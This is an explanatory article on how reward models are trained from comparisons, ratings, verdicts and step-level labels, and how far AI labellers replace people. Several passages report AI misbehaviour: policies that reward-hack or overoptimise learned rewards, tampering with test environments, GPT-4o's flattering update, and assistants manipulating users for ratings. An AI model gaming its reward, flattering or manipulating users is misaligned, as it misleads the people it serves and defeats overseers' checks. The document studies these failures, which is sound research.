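# Reward modelling from mixed feedback: how detailed the feedback should be, and how much of it AI should give

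## Reward models and the two choices behind their training data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning better answers. Developers train it on feedback about example answers, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, to write answers that score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the feedback no longer has to come from humans.

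Training uses a reward model because, for most useful tasks, nobody can write down a formula for a good output. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but an assistant that explains tax forms has no such score to learn from, and no team of people could mark every answer it produces in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the approach as separating what to achieve, which people teach through their feedback, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns by trial and error. The approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. How much easier depends on how much the judge has to write down (feedback granularity) and how much of the judging an AI system does (agent involvement).

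One example illustrates both choices. A user asks about the first Moon landing, and the policy answers, "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on its surface. The crew returned to Earth on 24 July." The second sentence is false because Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon with Armstrong while Collins stayed in orbit. This is answer A. Answer B is the same, but with Aldrin's name in place of Collins's.

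### From comparisons to scores

The most common training data are comparisons: a rater reads A and B and picks the better one. To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives to A, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings is used to estimate the chance that one player beats the other.

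Training then adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' picks. For each comparison the training program computes a loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what the rater chose:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the false answer A a score of 1.5 and the true answer B a score of 0.5, and the rater prefers B. The model's probability for that choice is σ(−1), about 0.27, so the loss is 1.31 (with natural logarithms). A training step raises r(B) and lowers r(A). If further steps bring the scores to 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, the probability of the rater's choice rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. A single score has no meaning on its own, because only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Adding a hundred points to both would not change the probability or the loss.

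Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. They removed the final layer, which picks the next word, and had the model output a single number instead. About 40 contractors supplied the data. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and one ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Two contractors agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the picks of contractors from their own training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors outside it with 69.6%. The model therefore agreed with a rater about as often as another rater would, which is respectable, but these figures measure agreement on preferences and not how often the model or the raters spotted a false sentence.

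A comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't include the quality that decided the choice, so the model has to infer it from statistical patterns across similar examples. Answers A and B differ in only one name, but most pairs differ in length, tone and content at once. A reward model may well learn that raters like longer answers when they actually liked correct ones.

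### Training the policy, and reward hacking

A reward model allows the policy to be trained without a person judging each answer. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy give to answer y for prompt x. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting policy. In their tests, raters preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*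 (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

The penalty on drift is needed because a reward model only approximates the judgement it learned from. Reward hacking occurs when the policy's answers score highly but lack the quality the score was meant to measure. If raters of Moon answers never check names but prefer exact dates, the reward model will favour exact dates, and the policy will learn to supply them whether or not they are right. Leike and colleagues reproduce a case from Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score kept climbing while the true game score collapsed.

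Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, and optimised against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the "gold" score from the large model first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R fitted the curve R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the starting policy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers the gold score. Training the smaller models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance. In this set-up, penalising drift from the starting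 policy worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. When K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%. This is a reason to care about what each label contains as well as how many there are. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fit the law closely. Extra comparisons may help even less with real data, because in the experiments the model that gave the labels also defined the truth and any label errors were random, whereas more comparisons do not correct a mistake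 that every rater makes.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term reward hacking more broadly, to include exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the environment in which a program runs, as well as exploiting a learned reward. Labels most directly affect the learned reward.

### How much the feedback says

Feedback granularity is how much detail a piece of feedback gives about what is wrong, where, and how to fix it. Comparisons have been so dominant that people often treat them as the only kind of feedback. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call comparisons a very limited way to give feedback and sort the alternatives along nine dimensions. They build on the reward-rational choice framework, which models every kind of feedback as a person's choice from a set of options. For building a reward model, five levels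 of granularity cover most cases.

| Rung | What it records about the Moon answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw verdict | "Contains a factual error: yes" | Which sentence, and what the error is |
| Comparison | "B is better than A" | Why, and whether either answer is any good |
| Localised label | "Sentence 1 true, sentence 2 false, sentence 3 true" | What is false about sentence 2 |
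| Critique | "Collins stayed in orbit. It was Aldrin who walked on the Moon with Armstrong." | The repaired text |
| Correction | "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on its surface." | The reason for the change, unless the rater adds it |

The order of the bottom two rungs is a convention. A flaw verdict on a stated criterion shows what kind of flaw an answer has, which a comparison does not, but a comparison can show which of two answers is better even when both pass or both fail. Ratings, such as the 1–7 overall quality scale that Ouyang and colleagues used alongside a list of yes-or-no questions, belong at about the same level because they also apply to the whole answer.

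*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, observes that developers often reduce critiques and step-by-step labels to a single number or a preference, so the detail is lost in training. In the survey's analysis of one large dataset, a rater's preference alone held most of the information needed to recover the majority preference, and scores and written comments added modestly to it. That test favoured the preference label, though, because its target was also a preference. The survey says that richer feedback is necessary for locating an error in a chain of reasoning.

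A generative reward model has an obvious place for written feedback because it writes a critique before it gives its judgement, whereas a standard reward model gives only a number. *IRPM* (2026) expresses the probability of a critique c and a score s for answer y to prompt x as p(c | x, y) × p(s | x, y, c), so the score depends on the critique. For the Moon answer, such a model might first write that Collins stayed in orbit and then give a low score. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these models from ordinary language models that a developer prompts to act as judge without training them for the task. A generative reward model does not need human critiques to learn. *IRPM* trains one on comparisons alone, so coarse feedback can produce detailed output.

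### Who gives the feedback

Agent involvement is the share of the judging that an AI system does. It too makes a ladder:

1. A person judges every item unaided.
2. A person judges every item after seeing an AI system's evidence, critique or verdict (rater assistance).
3. People judge some items and an AI labeller, a language model that gives feedback in a person's place, judges the rest. Routing is the version in which an estimate of who will judge better for the cost decides where each item goes.
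4. An AI labeller judges every item, while people write its instructions and check a sample of its labels.
5. An AI labeller judges every item and nobody checks the labels.

AI's share of the feedback is hardest to measure on the second rung, because a rater who reads the AI system's verdict and simply agrees with it has still technically made the judgement.

Researchers have gradually given AI a larger part in providing feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from human preferences to two groups working independently in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and people saw less than 1% of what the agent did. In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed that already-trained AI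 systems should help people evaluate work too complex for them to judge alone, for instance by summarising the plot of a novel that another system had written. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had AI do all the judging of harmfulness. A language model compared pairs of answers using about ten written principles, and the developers mixed its labels with human labels for helpfulness to train a single reward model.

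A developer can choose how detailed the feedback should be without fixing how much of it AI gives. When a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-down on the Moon answer, a person has given feedback with almost no detail. Bai and colleagues had a model criticise its own answer and then rewrite it, which is a full correction with no person involved. In the next stage of the same project, a model gave only comparisons. However, a person needs much longer to write a correction than to click a button, while an AI labeller only has to output a few more sentences.

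### What the choices trade against each other

Both choices affect accuracy, cost and the quality of oversight. The accuracy of the labels and the accuracy of the reward model trained on them both matter, and they can differ. The model can average out scattered errors by its raters, but it will reproduce an error they all share. Cost includes raters' time, computing for AI labellers, and the expert hours spent on instructions and checks.

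Oversight quality here means the chance that someone independent of the system being judged notices a flaw that matters. How much a second judge helps depends largely on independence. If two judges each miss one flaw in five for unrelated reasons, both miss only one in 25, but if the second repeats the first one's mistakes, they still miss one in five. This is a practical concern with AI judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of AI judge from different vendors.

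Human feedback does not guarantee good oversight either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update had been trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that the clicks had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The model had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

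## Labels on the whole answer: flaw verdicts, comparisons and ratings

A single mark on a whole answer takes the least work to give. In the earlier Moon example, answer A puts Collins on the surface and answer B correctly names Aldrin. The table shows four ways a rater can mark these answers, with the usual training loss for each, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's verdict.

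| Label | Example | What it leaves out | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw verdict | "A contains a factual error: yes" | Every other quality, and how bad the error is | −log p |
| Comparison | "B is better than A" | How much better, why, and whether either is good | −log σ(r(B) − r(A)) |
| Graded comparison | "B is much better than A", or "tied" | Why, and whether either is good | The comparison loss, adjusted for the grade |
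| Rating from 0 to 4 | "A: 1. B: 4." | Why, and any difference between answers with equal ratings | (r(A) − 1)² + (r(B) − 4)² |

For a flaw verdict, the rater reads one answer with one question in mind and can stop at the first false sentence. For a comparison, the rater reads two answers but needs no fixed standard of quality. A rating needs a standard that stays the same across answers and raters, which is hard to achieve because one rater may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4.

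The same labels can be used with different training losses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treated comparisons as verdicts on single answers, training a classifier to predict from each answer alone whether it had won. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two public datasets, although a "golden" reward model stood in for the human raters.

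### Grades and ties

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried three ways of training on comparisons that come with a strength. Their raters called one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gives a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Writing Δ for the preferred answer's lead in score, the losses are:

- regular: −log σ(Δ), which ignores the strength
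- margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

Suppose the rater calls B much better, a strength of 3, and the reward model scores B one point above A. The regular loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is high because it uses the strength as a target lead of about three points, while the scaled loss just counts the pair three times. If the model instead scores A three points above B, the scaled loss is the largest of the three, at 9.15. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%, and those trained with the other two scored 91.5%.

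The grades in this dataset also give some information about the kind of flaw. Under the rating instructions, raters should choose "slightly better" only when the two answers do not differ in correctness or in following instructions, and "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. B should therefore be graded "much better" than A, even though the two answers differ only in a name.

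Developers often collect grades and then discard them. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 models had raters choose among four strengths of preference, merged the top two for training and dropped the rest. Liu and colleagues propose turning every grade into a number Z instead: 1 if B is better, 0 if A is better, 0.5 for a tie and values in between for weaker preferences. The loss becomes

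−Z log σ(r(B) − r(A)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(A) − r(B))

With Z = 1, this is the ordinary comparison loss. With Z = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so a tie trains the model to give both answers the same score.

Their theory depends on one condition, marginal unbiasedness. The average label across raters must equal the share of the population that would prefer B, or E[Z] = P(B preferred to A). If that share is 80% and raters have two options, 80% pick B and the average label is 0.8. With a tie option, the average is still 0.8 if 60% pick B and 40% call a tie, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The tie option reduces the variance of the labels from 0.16 to 0.06, because individual labels are closer to 0.8 on average.

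With unlimited data the two scales would train the same reward model, because the loss is linear in Z and only the average label matters. The advantage of finer grades appears when data are limited, and Liu and colleagues express it through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit pure noise. To compute it, attach a random +1 or −1 to each of n training examples and find the model in the family whose losses line up best with those signs:

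(1/n) × E[max over models h of Σ εᵢ × loss of h on example i], where εᵢ is the random sign

If some model nearly always lines up well, the family is flexible enough to fit accidents of the sample, and a low training loss is weak evidence of good performance on new data. A two-option label amounts to a graded label plus noise, because a rater who sees a tie has to pick A or B at random, and a flexible family can fit that noise. Averaging out this noise cannot raise the complexity, because the best match to an average is never better than the average of the best matches. Two-option labels are therefore never better than a graded scale by this measure, and a scale that recorded the exact population share would be best. The theorem doesn't establish the size of the gain.

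The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because "slightly better" has to stand for the share of people who prefer that answer. Liu and colleagues suggest a guideline for raters that sets this share at 75%, but they use 80% in their experiments, and the conference summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example. The HelpSteer2 instructions instead define "slightly better" by the size of the difference between the answers. If everyone agrees that B is slightly better because its layout is tidier, the true share is 100% and a label of 0.75 is biased.

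In the experiments the condition held by construction, because no people gave the grades. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset, and Liu and colleagues drew labels of different fineness from it. They then trained two small models and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
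|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the finer labels added at most about half a point.

A second experiment fixed the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied how many were ties. Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties help, but their results are mixed. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose, with Gemma going from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% when half the pairs were ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear pattern. Gemma peaked at 84.9% with a quarter ties, then fell slightly below its no-ties score with more. Each tie replaced a decided pair, so ties were worth roughly as much as decided pairs. They also made the models far less overconfident. With a quarter ties, the Llama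 model's loss against the true probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

Developers still have a reason to forbid ties. HelpSteer2-Preference gave raters no tie option so that they would look harder for small differences. When the researchers averaged several raters' preferences, 22% of pairs still came out tied at zero, and the researchers left those pairs out of training. The loss that Liu and colleagues propose could have used them for training.

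### Ratings against comparisons

Public datasets usually contain either ratings or comparisons, so a difference between reward models trained on them could come from the prompts or the raters rather than the type of label. HelpSteer2-Preference avoids this problem by collecting both from the same raters, who scored each of two answers to a prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the answers. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label.

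Helpfulness ratings and graded comparisons scored about the same on RewardBench, at 93.0% and 92.7%, while bare comparisons scored 91.5%. Using all five ratings instead of helpfulness alone lowered the score slightly, to 92.4%. Training on ratings first and graded comparisons second gave the best result, 93.7%, or 94.1% after a further adjustment to the model's weights. When *HelpSteer2-Preference* replaced the real comparisons in that second stage with ones calculated from the ratings, the category scores averaged 92.9%, no better than ratings alone. People therefore seem to notice something when comparing two answers that their separate ratings don't capture. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still had a consistent preference.

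These differences are small. The sampling error on each score is about half a point, and the researchers reported whichever saved version of each model did best on RewardBench itself. The results support the claim that ratings and graded comparisons are about equally good, but they don't establish which is better.

The choice between ratings and comparisons matters more for how a developer can use the scores. A model trained on ratings gives scores on the raters' scale, so a developer can throw out every answer below 3. Scores from a model trained on comparisons aren't tied to a scale like this. For example, the best HelpSteer2-Preference model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one as the worse one.

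Training on the raters' written reasons did not help in this study. A model trained to write a rater's reasons and then choose scored 88.1%, while one trained to output only the choice scored 90.0%. The dataset had just 6,600 tasks with free-form reasons, and the researchers warn that more structured reasons might give a different result.

Both formats depended on heavy filtering. Three to five people judged each pair, and their raw agreement was only moderate, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. On this scale 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count most. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose judgements averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The reward model scored 1.4 points lower when the researchers kept the disputed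 pairs and all the judgements. But the filtering also weakens oversight, because if four raters overlook Collins and a fifth catches the error, it discards the fifth rater's correct judgement.

### Naming the criterion

Grades and ratings of overall quality still leave out the reason for a judgement, and a reward model may learn the wrong one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected about 40,000 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 people and tested the resulting models on RM-Bench. In that benchmark's chat section, the incorrect answer is a good answer with an error inserted, sometimes by changing a single word, much like the swap of Collins for Aldrin. A model trained on the English comparisons scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. For a model trained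 on comparisons in other languages, the figure dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both groups of raters had been asked for their preferences, but length affected the English-trained model's scores much more.

Raters can also have several good reasons at once for preferring an answer. Those comparing code had instructions to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A model trained only on these code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts and guessing would give about 50%.

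A flaw verdict avoids this mixing of reasons because it names its criterion. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, made such verdicts out of written comments. They started with HelpSteer3's comments, up to three per answer and each two to ten sentences long. A language model, DeepSeek V3, turned each comment into named principles with a verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported it. The researchers then filtered the output:

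1. They removed principles whose quotation did not match the comment (2.2%), and excluded "helpfulness" as too general.
2. They dropped the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partially, because words like "slightly" have no agreed meaning.
3. They kept a principle only if every other rater of that answer had raised a similar one, as measured by the similarity of their text embeddings.

The last filter was by far the strictest, leaving about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles, or 33,000 after merging those that different raters shared. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority view matched the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time.

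The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is log P(yes) − log P(no), which takes no more computation than generating one token. Wang and colleagues compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers. The principle model scored higher on both RM-Bench (83.6% against 78.5%) and JudgeBench (76.3% against 68.9%). It did much better on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where length or formatting favours the wrong answer (80.5% against 64.2%), but worse on the easy pairs, where style favours the right answer (85.5% against 89.2%). We would expect this pattern if the Bradley–Terry model relied more on style.

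Part of the model's advantage came from the researchers giving it the principle that best suited each category of question at test time. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, its lead shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0 on JudgeBench and from 5.1 to 3.4 on RM-Bench. A simpler model trained on one yes-or-no question, whether all three raters had found the answer helpful, also beat the Bradley–Terry model, with 79.9% and 71.4%. So binary labels can compete with comparisons even without a long list of principles, at least when the raters are unanimous.

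The researchers also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which three people agreed that one answer met a stated principle and the other did not. The principle model led by only 91.6% to 89.5% on this set, and was slightly behind on the accuracy items. A generative version that reasons before its verdict did better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench (86.2% and 81.4%), but it scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench and took over 10 seconds per item instead of under a tenth of a second. Using it as a training signal raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, which uses an AI judge, from 44.0 to 55.6.

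RLBFF does not show that good verdicts take little work to collect, because its labels began as paragraphs of human writing and most of what the language model extracted from them went unused. Raters can answer yes-or-no questions directly, as they did for PrincipleBench's labels, but then someone has to choose the questions in advance, and a checklist that covers only clarity and repetition will miss Collins.

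### What a preference already contains

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, the August 2026 survey, uses the same HelpSteer3 data but reaches a conclusion more favourable to comparisons. It finds that one rater's preference holds most of the information needed to recover the majority preference. The survey measures this using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To estimate it, the survey trains a simple classifier to predict the majority preference from one rater's preference, then adds that rater's score and finally the rater's written reasons. Each improvement in prediction, measured in bits, is the information the added label contributes.

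The target gives the preference label an advantage for two reasons. It is itself a preference, and the rater whose label the classifier sees is one of those whose votes decide the majority. Even if three raters tossed coins, each would agree with the majority three times in four, and a single toss would provide about 0.19 bits of information about the majority, out of a possible one bit. HelpSteer3 strengthens this effect by keeping the three raters who agree most and dropping pairs on which even they differ widely, so one preference often settles the majority and leaves the other labels little to add.

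According to the survey, written feedback also explains how strong a preference is and when raters disagree. The written reasons added a large amount of information about strength, 0.89 bits, while reasons shuffled between raters added none. Some of this gain is almost automatic, because the example justifications that HelpSteer2-Preference gave its raters open with phrases like "slightly better" and "much better", and HelpSteer3's instructions build on that guidance. A classifier may therefore only be detecting the strength rating restated in words.

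To avoid circularity, the survey predicts disagreement from the two answers alone, without using what raters wrote about them. The answers explained 10.4% of the variation in disagreement overall, and between 0.6% and 4.3% within general, code and science questions. This suggests that some pairs are predictably contentious, which could help a developer decide where to collect more judgements. It does not support asking raters to write more, because the prediction doesn't use written feedback.

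The survey also included a test that did use the comments. It represented texts as vectors and measured how closely the difference between the comments on two answers matched the direction of the difference between the answers. The link was weak but consistent, with an average similarity of 0.07 on a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.

The analysis supports only the claim that extra detail adds little to a preference when the goal is to predict which answer most raters will prefer. The survey did not measure information about whether an answer contains a false sentence, which a developer may want to know instead. RLBFF suggests that the comments contain this information, since a model trained on verdicts extracted from them was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

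### When an expert can only rule an answer out

Sometimes people can give only a coarse verdict. A cardiologist may be certain that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, study how to use such judgements on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. They assume that each of a question's K options has its own specialist, and they ask one specialist, chosen at random, whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a "complementary label", which rules out only that option.

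These labels can measure an AI system's accuracy without an answer key. Let q be the share of questions with a complementary label on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. A correct answer always avoids it, while a wrong answer hits it once in K − 1 times, because the specialist was chosen at random. The accuracy A is therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

A complementary label names one wrong option. If a system avoids that option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. With K options and accuracy A, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, or about four in this example.

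On questions from a US medical licensing exam, accuracy estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key, though they varied more than estimates from 300 ordinary labels. The method was much less precise on a Japanese dataset where the task is to identify which of 16 industries a financial report belongs to. The system was right only about a fifth of the time, so it took roughly 70 complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. With 15 complementary labels for each ordinary one, the estimate from complementary labels alone had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Combining both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, reduced this to 6.5 points, slightly better than ordinary labels alone.

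Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They tried both q and the corrected accuracy as the search target and reported whichever did better. They did not train a reward model, and they generated the experts' answers from known answer keys, so their simulated specialists were never wrong about their own fields. The formula also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one correct. A free-text answer has no such list, and an expert who rules out one error has not ruled out the others.

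## Marking where an answer goes wrong

Two of the three sentences in answer A are true, but a low score for the answer penalises all three. Working out which part of an answer earned the score is called credit assignment, and the problem arises first in training the reward model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a model given only the label "wrong" for a solution has to infer where the mistake is. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. The same problem then arises in training the policy, because a single score makes every sentence in the answer more likely or less likely together.

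Localised labels can help with both. A reward model that has learned which sentences are faulty can score each sentence separately, and the policy can learn from those scores.

### A reward for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, built a training method on this idea. Usually the policy receives one reward, at the last token of its answer (a token is a word or part of a word). In their method, called Fine-Grained RLHF, several reward models each look for one type of error and give a reward at the end of every unit of text they judge. The reward at token t is

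r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ [t ends unit j] × wₖ × Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log(π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ))

Here Rₖ is the reward model for error type k, wₖ is its weight, and the square bracket equals 1 at the last token of unit j and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual per-token penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

The reward model for factual errors gives +1 to a sentence without an error and −1 to a sentence with one, and its weight is 0.5. The rewards below assume that it judges the Moon answers correctly. For comparison, they are also shown with each answer's total given at the end.

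| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, reward per sentence | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B, reward per sentence | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer A, one reward at the end | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B, one reward at the end | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

Both methods score B one point higher. With a reward per sentence, the whole difference falls on the second sentence, where the error is, but with one reward at the end, it falls on the third sentence, which is identical in the two answers. The training algorithm passes rewards back to earlier tokens, but they weaken with distance. At a typical decay of 5% per token, a reward at the end reaches the false sentence, about ten tokens back, at no more than 60% of its strength. The true sentence in between receives more. A second network that predicts future reward can partly correct this,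 but it also has to learn from scores that don't show where the error is.

Wu and colleagues used a test on toxic language to isolate the effect of where in a text the reward is given. They trained two policies with the same toxicity detector. One received a single reward for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, which was positive if the sentence had lowered the toxicity score and negative if it had raised it, by the amount of the change. These sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so only their placement differed. The researchers drew four outputs per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards needed more calls to the detector.

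### What the marks cost and what they bought

The toxicity test needed no new human labels. For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues had people mark errors in answers to ambiguous factual questions. Raters rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore chose a unit for each type of error:

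| Error type | Unit | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 70.9% (on pairs) |

A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of error.

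Raters took about six minutes per question, whether they marked the errors in one answer and rewrote it or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. The similar times make the experiment a fair test of how to use a fixed amount of rater time, but they don't show that marking errors is as quick as making a single comparison.

People then checked the trained policies' answers to 200 new questions. The policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences, and less of its text was irrelevant or repetitive. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Its advantage in overall quality was less clear. It won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, a gap of 12 answers that could be due to chance.

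Separate reward models can also conflict, so a developer who collects labels by error type still has to decide how much weight to give each type. The relevance model penalises background information, while the completeness model rewards it. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers grew 76% longer because the policy copied from its source passages. When they removed the factual model, the share of sentences which that model classed as free of factual errors fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third and lowered the same share from 86.0% to 76.0%.

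### Labels on steps of reasoning

The natural unit for feedback on a mathematical solution is the step. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. Raters marked the first step with a major mistake, and the researchers labelled every earlier step correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

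Outcome labels and step labels led to similar final-answer error rates, 14.8% and 14.1%, when a reward model chose among 96 solutions to each problem. Uesato and colleagues also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step, such as stating that there are two days in a day. This rate was 19.8% for a policy trained only to reach correct answers and 11.4% for one trained on human-written solutions, although their final-answer error rates were close (23.5% and 22.3%).

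The outcome reward model predicted the human step labels fairly well, matching them 85% of the time, compared with only 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Training a policy against this model, instead of directly against final answers, cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. By contrast, an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users.

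Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their raters also stopped at the first mistake. This took about as much work as judging the whole solution, since a rater without an answer key has to find a mistake to call a solution wrong. Stopping early suits a proof, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but it suits the Moon answer less well, because the third sentence is true regardless of the second.

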